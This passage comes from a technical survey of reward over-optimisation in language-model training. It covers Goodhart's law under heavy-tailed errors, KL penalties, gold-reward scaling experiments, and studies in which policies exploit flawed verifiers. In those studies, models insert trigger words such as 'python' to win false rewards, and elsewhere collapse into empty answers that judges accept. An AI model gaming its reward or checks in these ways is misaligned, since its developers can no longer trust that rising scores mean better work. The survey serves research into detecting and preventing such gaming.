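|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
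| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

A batch of 100 answers has about a 10% chance of including a badly misjudged one. The chance rises to 63% for a batch of 1,000, and a batch of 10,000 almost certainly includes several. Whenever a batch includes one, it is selected, and its true quality is on average no better than that of an answer picked at random. A developer therefore gets most of the benefit of selection by stopping at 100 answers and loses it by trying 10,000.

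### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so extreme errors remain relatively likely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy, and examine how well the measure correlates with the goal among the top-scoring candidates. They prove that the outcome of hard selection depends on whether the discrepancy is heavy-tailed.

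When the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, the correlation among top candidates goes to zero extremely slowly. When the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, true quality rises to a plateau. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further selection neither helps nor harms. In their strong version, the discrepancy follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed form. The correlation can then turn negative, and true quality rises before falling back to the level of a random pick.

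For errors of this last kind, they give a rough guide to how selective a developer can safely be. A developer can pick the top 14% of candidates if the measure has an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal, but picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The guide does not apply when true quality also has a heavy tail. The harm then starts much later, and if that tail is heavier than the error's, selecting on the measure works very well.

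El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how strongly users come to like whatever they've already seen. They tried 100,000 settings, and the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The setting with the highest measured score, about 61,000, had a true value of only 986, while the best setting had a true value of about 56,500. They don't present this toy model as strong evidence about real systems, but its measure would pass most ordinary checks.

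### KL divergence and how far training has moved the policy

Developers try to limit such losses by keeping the trained policy close to the original one. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For an original policy π₀ and a trained policy π, it is

KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. For each answer we take the ratio of its new probability to its old one and then the logarithm of that ratio, and we average over the answers that the new policy gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If training changes nothing, the divergence is 0. If the original model gave a certain answer once in 100 times and the trained model always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

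Keeping the best of n answers also produces a new policy, whose KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 and 10 nats for the best of 60,000. In reinforcement learning, developers typically penalise the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, using a multiple that is either fixed or adjusted to keep the divergence near a target. They hope this keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model learned from, where the reward model's errors are small.

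Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection fails if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the probability of an error above t points is 1/t³, so that the original model makes errors above 1,000 points once in a billion answers. A policy that makes them once in 100 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by at least 10 points while diverging from the original model by only about 0.15 nats. A policy that makes errors above a million points once in 100,000 answers raises the average just as much while diverging by 0.0003 nats. Neither policy gives noticeably better answers than the original. If the probability of an error above t fell as e^(−t) instead, each of these policies would diverge from the original by about 10 nats.

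Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the KL penalty makes the true quality of the best policy rise without limit, provided that the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality and that quality has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each, and 16,000 answers from a chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The best example they found scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model was very unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of answers would require more than 13 nats of divergence from the chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. A stronger search might still find a worse example.

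Optimisation can still fail with light-tailed errors if those errors are not independent of true quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes errors on mediocre ones, whose true quality lies between −1 and 1. These errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, because such errors are far more common than outstanding answers. True quality therefore levels off near 1 however high the score climbs.

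*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), a follow-up to El-Mhamdi and Hoang, also drops the assumption of independence. In one of its cases, true quality falls as selection tightens, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Ruling out heavy tails therefore does not rule out harm, and a developer still needs to know which kinds of answer the reward model gets wrong.

### Measuring the rise and fall

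Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on this question at OpenAI. Measuring a policy's true quality at many points in training would have taken a huge number of human comparisons, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model already trained on real human preferences. They defined true quality as this model's score, which they called the gold reward.

The gold model compared pairs of answers and always preferred the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each of these proxies, either by keeping the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

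The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score measured from the starting policy, they fitted two curves:

best of n: gold score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. The curves imply that optimisation should stop where the gold score peaks, which for best-of-n is at d = α/(2β). The score returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the score returns to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose these forms by trial and error, but the best-of-n curve, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

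Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. They interpret α as the effect of selecting on noise and attribute β mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Selection on independent, normally distributed noise could not explain the results alone, because it would never make the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues, who found light tails in the models they tested, suspect that the decline comes from errors that depend on an answer's true quality.

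More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons, all of them new, improved the results, but making four passes through the same comparisons was no better than making one.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They tested only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Other evidence is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which more capable agents earned higher proxy rewards but lower true rewards than weaker ones, and other work in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one.

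The experiment also tested a KL penalty directly. For a given KL divergence, the penalty gave a higher proxy score but no better gold score. In effect, it did no more than stopping training earlier would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning needed a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score.

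Developers can collect fresh comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect of this without testing it, by assuming that α and β stay the same in each round. Splitting the same total distance into k rounds then raises the final gold score by β d log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the second round adds as much as the third and fourth together. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also stresses these diminishing returns.

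### How much optimisation a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the result depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M.

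The argument treats optimisation as choosing one answer from a large pool. Each answer has a gold score drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the pool is relevant to any given prompt. The original policy's choices don't depend on the scores, so its average score is the mean of the distribution.

The KL budget gives one limit on the gain. By a standard inequality from information theory, a policy within K nats of the original can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-n matches this limit, since its divergence is about log n and the best of n normal draws beats the mean by about σ√(2 log n).

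The comparisons give another. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about the rest, so at best it picks the top answer among those 2pM. The expected gain from that is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Since both limits apply,

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Aouad and colleagues then show how to come close to this limit. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking with no more than M comparisons. For large M and K, picking the highest-ranked relevant answer gives a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. Ranking the answers by their share of wins also works with noisy labels, if there are enough labels.

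The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. If we ignore p, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%, from 2.5 to 3.6. Doubling it from 2.5 would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They drew 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, sampled 600 answers to each and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They then measured the gold score on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers each. Besides best-of-n, they tried an idealised form of reinforcement learning, in which they reweighted the sampled answers by their proxy scores.

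With noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. Making the gold model's choices random, which changed about a third of the labels, lowered the figure to about 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log M and plain log M each explained 99%, compared with 80% for the square root of M and 57% for M. The test could not separate the first two, but the larger proxies trained on noiseless labels favoured the square root of log M. The data therefore convincingly rule out fast growth but support the exact formula less firmly. Each fit used ten reward models.

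Aouad and colleagues advise increasing the KL budget in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimising. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about 2.3 more nats, which for best-of-n means choosing from about ten times as many answers. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, so the advice gives the budget's rate of growth but not its size. If p were one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons would support about 5.7 nats, or roughly the best of 800 answers.

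This advice is provisional for two reasons. First, the experiment only chose among or reweighted answers that an existing model had written, and never trained a policy. Second, it reported the peak gold score for each proxy, which the experimenters found by looking at the gold scores, and a developer who works with human experts has no such scores.

### Capable agents with a misspecified goal

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study systems that are extremely good at achieving whatever their proxy rewards. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fully capable agent will do worse than an untrained one unless its proxy contains a great deal of information about the true goal.

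In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. An agent with an arbitrary goal would end up with a safe outcome with probability q, and the designers want a probability of at least v. The agent can bring about only some outcomes, and the designers don't know which when they write the proxy. If each outcome turns out to be attainable with probability a, the proxy needs at least

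(1/a) × [ v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)) ]

bits of information about the true goal. The bracket reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a arises because most of the safe outcomes that the designers identify will prove unattainable, so they need a long list of alternatives.

Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the designers want even odds of getting a safe one, and each outcome is attainable with probability one in a million. The formula then gives about 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger numbers because they imagine outcomes as long histories. Each history might take terabytes to specify, and millions or billions of alternatives would be needed.

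The theorem assumes that the designers fix the proxy in advance and that it rewards outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them. It also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy that scores highest. Its most important assumption is that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is safe gives no information about any other. Real reward models are useful because they generalise from answers people have compared to answers they haven't. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that a group may be about as hard to attain as a single outcome. The strength of their warning depends on this claim, which is plausible for some environments but which they don't establish in general.

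More hopefully, they also prove that optimising some proxy to a limited strength will do better than an untrained policy, however little information the designers can supply. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured fits this result, though the proof doesn't provide a way to find the right strength.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. Gao and colleagues made successful predictions with their curves, but only after fitting them to gold scores. The argument is stronger for a system trained on real expert judgements, because the developer usually has no independent measure of truth to fit curves to. However, the argument does not show where the limit should be.

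### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Such a proxy would avoid all these problems. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, any nontrivial unhackable proxy has to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* notes the trivial exception, a constant reward. It gives every answer the same score, so a system cannot learn anything from it.

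Ranking policies correctly is much harder than ranking answers, because a policy can mix answers. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 1.5 and 2, which is the right order. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time has a true value of 1.2 and a proxy score of 1.2. Always giving the middle answer instead raises the proxy score to 1.5 but lowers the true value to 1. To rule out such cases, the proxy must preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between answers as well as their order.

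Even random errors in the comparisons distort those gaps by shrinking large ones more than small ones. Almost any reward model trained on people's choices is therefore hackable in this sense. But the theorem only proves that a harmful change exists, and training may not produce it. In the example, a policy trained to the highest possible proxy score would always give the best answer.

### The gap that the gold score hides

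In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the gold model both supplies the labels and defines the truth, so the labels are correct by definition. The experiments therefore measure how far a reward model departs from its labels under optimisation, but not how far the labels depart from the truth. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

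We can extend the normal example to include the reward model. Suppose the experts' judgement is true quality plus an error, and the reward model's score is the experts' judgement plus a further error, with true quality and the two errors independent and standard normal. On average, the answer the reward model scores highest out of 1,000 has a score of 5.6, an expert rating of 3.7 and a true quality of 1.9.

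An experimenter who treats the experts as the gold standard sees the drop from a proxy score of 5.6 to an expert rating of 3.7. Enough data and a large enough model might eliminate the reward model's error. The proxy score and the experts' rating would then both be 4.6, so the experimenter would see no gap. But the chosen answer's true value would be only 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the answer were chosen by true quality.

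Independent, normally distributed errors are also the favourable case. If experts give a large bonus to some rare kind of wrong answer, the last column of the earlier table applies even to a perfect copy of the experts. With more optimisation, their approval would keep rising while true quality fell. Gao and colleagues measured a peak in the labeller's approval, and true quality could peak earlier. Checking this requires knowing the right answers independently of the labeller, as in experiments that plant errors in a verifier or test whether a trained model misleads people about facts the researchers know.

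The synthetic design may also understate the gap it does measure. All the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment, both gold and proxy, started from the same family of language models. The gold and proxy models may therefore have shared tendencies that a reward model doesn't share with people, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such a correlation could limit how well their results transfer.

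### KL limits, ensembles and pessimism

The common remedies address the reward model's departures from its labels. A KL limit keeps the policy near the answers that people judged. An ensemble combines several reward models, trained from different random starting points for instance, and may use their average or lowest score. The models' scores are likely to differ where the comparisons provide little evidence about an answer, so combining them reduces the score of an answer that only one model overrates. Pessimism similarly subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the score, which reduces the policy's gain from answers unlike any that people compared.

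Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles and pessimistic adjustments reduced over-optimisation, though one study's title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. This limit makes sense because reward models that share training data and architecture can all make the same mistake. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the reward also prevents the worst effects of heavy tails. But a cap can distort the goal. For example, a trading program with a capped reward would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

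None of these methods corrects the labels. In the earlier example, 60% of doctors prefer a wrong answer with an invented reference. If the original model invents references in 1% of its answers, a policy that always invents them diverges from the original by only 4.6 nats, less than choosing the best of 1,000 answers does. A tighter limit would reduce invented references, but would restrict improvements in the same way. In an ensemble of ten reward models trained on the doctors' choices, all ten would score the answer with the invented reference higher. Pessimism would make little difference either, because with enough comparisons there is hardly any uncertainty to subtract.

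## Experiments that plant known errors in the reward

In the experiments with a gold reward model, the labels were correct by definition. Other researchers choose tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums or short pieces of code, and corrupt the verifier or the answer key in a known way. They then train a language model on the corrupted rewards and measure its accuracy with the original verifier. The corrupted verifier stands in for a fallible expert, so the researchers can see how each kind of mistake affects the trained model.

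Most of these experiments use group-relative reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates several answers to each question and the verifier scores each answer. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of verifier errors. They conclude that the damage depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

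### Random errors

If a verifier makes random errors, with false-positive rate a and false-negative rate b, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is 1 − a − b times what it would be with a perfect verifier. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the average push towards right answers is 70% as strong. Training moves in the same direction, but more slowly. If the two rates add up to 1, right and wrong answers get the same average reward, and the policy can't learn from it. If they add up to more than 1, wrong answers get more reward, and training makes the policy worse. The scaling is exact only if rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation.

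In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for whole questions, counting every right answer to those questions as wrong and every wrong answer as right. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even with 40% of questions reversed. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. With 50% reversed it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although the formula gives a factor of 0.4 and therefore predicts slow progress.

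Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the error rate more finely. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests, and evaluated it on 90 others. Each time a problem came up in training, there was a set probability that they would reverse every test result for all 16 answers to it. The score is roughly the share of tests passed. Late in training, it averaged 0.890 without errors. The average was less than 1 percentage point lower at error rates from 5% to 20%, and 2 points lower at 30%. The best score during training was 8 points lower than without errors at an error rate of 40%, and 30 points lower at 50%.

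Each average comes from three to six runs, and at low error rates the uncertainty is larger than the differences. At a 20% error rate, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Even at 50%, the model's best score was 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. Plesner and colleagues had left one part of the reward intact, a penalty for answers without a code block, so the model could still learn to present its code properly.

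Reversing the results of individual answers did more damage than reversing whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 for individual answers and 0.891 for whole groups, compared with 0.900 without errors. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage in it, so nine groups in ten still push the policy the right way. An error in a single answer can change the ranking within the group and also shifts the average that the other answers are measured against. The comparison for individual answers is based on only two runs.

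Plesner and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, each between 5% and 50%. For each group, they randomly decided whether to turn all passes into failures, with a probability equal to the false-negative rate, and whether to turn all failures into passes, with a probability equal to the false-positive rate. The rewards were correct if they made neither change and reversed if they made both. If they made only one, every test-scored answer earned the same reward, so the group carried no information about correctness. The best score was 0.896 with a false-negative rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, 0.878 with the two rates swapped, and 0.781 with both at 50%. The difference between the first two scores does not show that false positives do more harm, because swapping the rates leaves the probabilities of correct, reversed and uninformative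 rewards unchanged. Each combination also had only one random seed.

Rad and colleagues' experiments on code, which Gupta and Joshi describe, give better evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives. With 1 − a − b held at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for correct rewards. One plausible reason is that most answers are wrong early in training. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are right. With a false positive rate a of 0.6 and a false negative rate b of 0.1, the verifier rewards 9 right answers and 54 wrong ones. With the rates swapped, it rewards 4 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which is a much better mixture to learn from.

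Despite their paper's title, Plesner and colleagues say they have not established a general threshold for tolerable error or tested mistakes that persist. They did replace the tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion. The smaller judge kept giving higher scores while the policy's performance on the real tests fell. There was only one run per judge, but the pattern resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

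### Gains that need no correct reward

Qwen models' tolerance of reward errors needs a separate check, because some of them improve on familiar tests even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse.

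Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B did so in only 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore repeated the test with newly generated arithmetic problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards and made at most small, unstable gains with random ones. Its performance collapsed quickly with inverted rewards.

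Memory of the test probably doesn't fully explain these results. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that noisy rewards also worked on some logic tasks that suited the model, but failed on harder ones. Other researchers point to a detail of the training algorithm that amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. If any of these explanations is right, part of the 72.0% that Lv and colleagues obtained with 40% of questions reversed may reflect ability the model had before training. The collapse of Llama-3.1-8B could be a better guide to what happens on tasks that a model cannot already do.

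### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors on the same task, adding and subtracting three to six long decimal numbers. They trained two models for 500 steps, with four answers per question, then tested them on 500 new questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that were actually correct.

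| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
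| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after losing half of the rewards for its correct answers. Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid the layout that the verifier rejected. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the sums. A policy that avoids false negatives still has to answer correctly to earn the reward, whereas false positives let it earn the reward with wrong answers.

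The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned a different habit with each. Qwen learned to start its answers with "Certainly" and then mostly reasoned correctly. But once all four answers to a question earn the full reward, their advantages are all zero, so the policy stops learning even though it still gets many sums wrong. With "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as its supposed output. The verifier rewarded this more reliably than real attempts at the sum, so the models lost arithmetic skills they already had.

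To predict which outcome a trigger will produce, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage. They take a sample of answers from the untrained model, calculate each answer's advantage using the correct verifier, and average over the answers that contain the trigger. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are right more often than others. They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-token phrases as triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

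| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Frequent phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training and did little harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau, whether they were frequent or rare at the start.

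Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a rule that the loss follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The product separates the plateaus from the collapse but predicts the size of the loss poorly. The product for "Reason step by" is only twice that for "let me verify", yet "Reason step by" destroyed the model's ability and "let me verify" hardly affected it. The rule is also hard to apply, because calculating the conditional advantage requires a correct verifier and a list of suspected triggers.

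A trigger has to work reliably to be worth exploiting. When "python" earned the false reward 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. When it worked half the time, the models did not exploit it. A wrong answer with a trigger that works half the time earns 0.5 on average, while a right answer always earns 1, so learning to add earns more reward in the end. That does not explain why the models ignored the trigger early on, when only about a fifth of their answers were right.

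The policy also has to be able to produce the trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in this task, so it learned as if the verifier were correct. In another test, the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a certain range. Most of these ranges were hard for the models to hit consistently, and the error usually only delayed training.

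A verifier's error rate at the start of training can be misleading. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted nearly correct numbers and halved its range of tolerance by accepting errors only above the correct answer or only below it. This verifier made fewer mistakes at first but produced worse models, especially with OLMo. The researchers suggest that one-sided errors teach the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

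Using the correct verifier on some training steps helped more with plateaus than with collapse. When Egashira and colleagues used it once every ten steps, training that would have plateaued was mostly just delayed. To prevent the collapse caused by "python", they had to use it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Planted triggers are simpler than the flaws of real verifiers, but Gupta and Joshi cite cases in which policies trained against language-model judges collapsed into giving empty or meaningless answers that the judges accepted. Real false positives are not always exploitable, though. In a study by Zhang, incomplete tests for programming problems inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems, and false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

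### Wrong answer keys

When the answer key is wrong on a question, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts only those that repeat the key's mistake. The policy cannot exploit these errors with a single trick, because the wrong answer is different for each question. But if the key contains a mistake that the policy already tends to make, training reinforces that mistake.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used the model's own wrong answers as the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose. Compared with training on correct keys, accuracy was 1.5 points lower with 10% of the keys wrong and 9.8 points lower with all of them wrong. When the models had several attempts at each question, they solved fewer questions than before training.

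The study challenges earlier claims that models can learn to reason well from entirely wrong data. Zhu and Kang checked their supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% were right. In some cases the original answer key was incomplete, and in others the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. A dataset described as 100% wrong may therefore reward right answers to about one question in six.

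One reason the loss was only 9.8 points with every key wrong is that a wrong key still usually gives a wrong answer the correct reward, because two wrong answers rarely match. Gupta and Joshi mention an experiment by Zuo and colleagues in which the model's most common answer served as the key. At the start, only 37% of the keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were. A policy can also gain from a useless key by learning to finish its answers in the required format.

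These results need not conflict with those of Lv and colleagues, who found that reversing the reward on 40% of questions lowered the score by less than 4 points. Reversing the reward on a question rewards all of its wrong answers equally, so the policy has no particular mistake to learn. An answer key made from the model's own errors rewards one specific mistake that the model already makes. An expert who writes an answer key may make the same mistakes as a model trained on human text, and the experiment that used the model's own errors is closer to that situation.

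### Correcting the policy gradient

If the verifier's error rates are known, a developer can correct for them in the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the model's parameters to raise the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two ways to do this.

The backward correction replaces the verifier's reward r, which is 0 or 1, with

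(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer earns 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one earns −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. A right answer has an 80% chance of acceptance, so on average it earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1. A wrong answer earns 0 on average. These averages equal the rewards a perfect verifier would give.

This method requires both error rates, and it amplifies chance variation when they are high. If both rates were 45%, the divisor would be 0.1, and the policy would receive 5.5 points for an accepted answer and −4.5 for a rejected one. Cai and colleagues tested the backward correction with slightly wrong rates and found that it performed worse when they overestimated the rates.

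The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, b. It multiplies each answer's contribution to the gradient by b if the verifier accepts the answer and by b − 1 if the verifier rejects it. In the example, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then contribute 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 on average, and wrong answers contribute 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less probable, and right ones become more probable because the probabilities must add up to 1. The false-positive rate affects only the size of the step, which a developer can offset by adjusting the learning rate.

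Both corrections have to bypass the usual group calculation, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. This calculation cancels any adjustment that only shifts and stretches the rewards, such as the backward correction. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the update.

An appeals procedure estimates the false-negative rate during training. A rule-based checker compares each final answer with the answer key, and a small language model re-examines a random sample of the rejections. Suppose the checker accepts 600 answers and rejects 400, and the model overturns 10 of the 40 rejections it re-examines. That suggests about 100 of the 400 rejections were wrong, so the estimated false-negative rate is 100/(600 + 100), or 14%. The estimate assumes that the checker's acceptances are right and that the small model judges the appeals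 correctly.

Cai and colleagues tested this on four models and six sets of mathematics problems, with these average percentages of correct answers:

| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
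| Checker with overturned rejections | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Checker with appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker. Simply rewarding the answers that the small model reinstated gave worse results than the plain checker for three of the four models, perhaps because some of those answers were wrong.

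The gains were larger with planted errors. In one test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on their format. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, although right answers still received higher rewards on average than wrong ones. The score reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The corrections can therefore work when error rates vary somewhat, even though their derivation assumes constant rates.

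It is less clear how much of this improvement depends on knowing the error rates. With random errors, the uncorrected gradient already points in the right direction on average. Egashira and colleagues describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate, so a developer might get some of the same benefit by tuning that rate directly.

Neither correction can identify which answers the verifier has misjudged. On Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, the forward correction failed even when given the true error rates, and only rechecking the keys helped. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against an exploitable false positive. There is little reason to expect either to work in that case, because both always favour accepted answers over rejected ones. If the verifier accepts every answer containing "python", training with a corrected gradient will still make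 that word more common.

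## Experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker or mistaken teacher

A large language model has already learned much from ordinary text before any expert grades its answers. If the experts' labels are partly wrong, training on them might teach the model to repeat the mistakes. Or it might do little more than show the model which task the developers want, which the model then does using abilities it already has.

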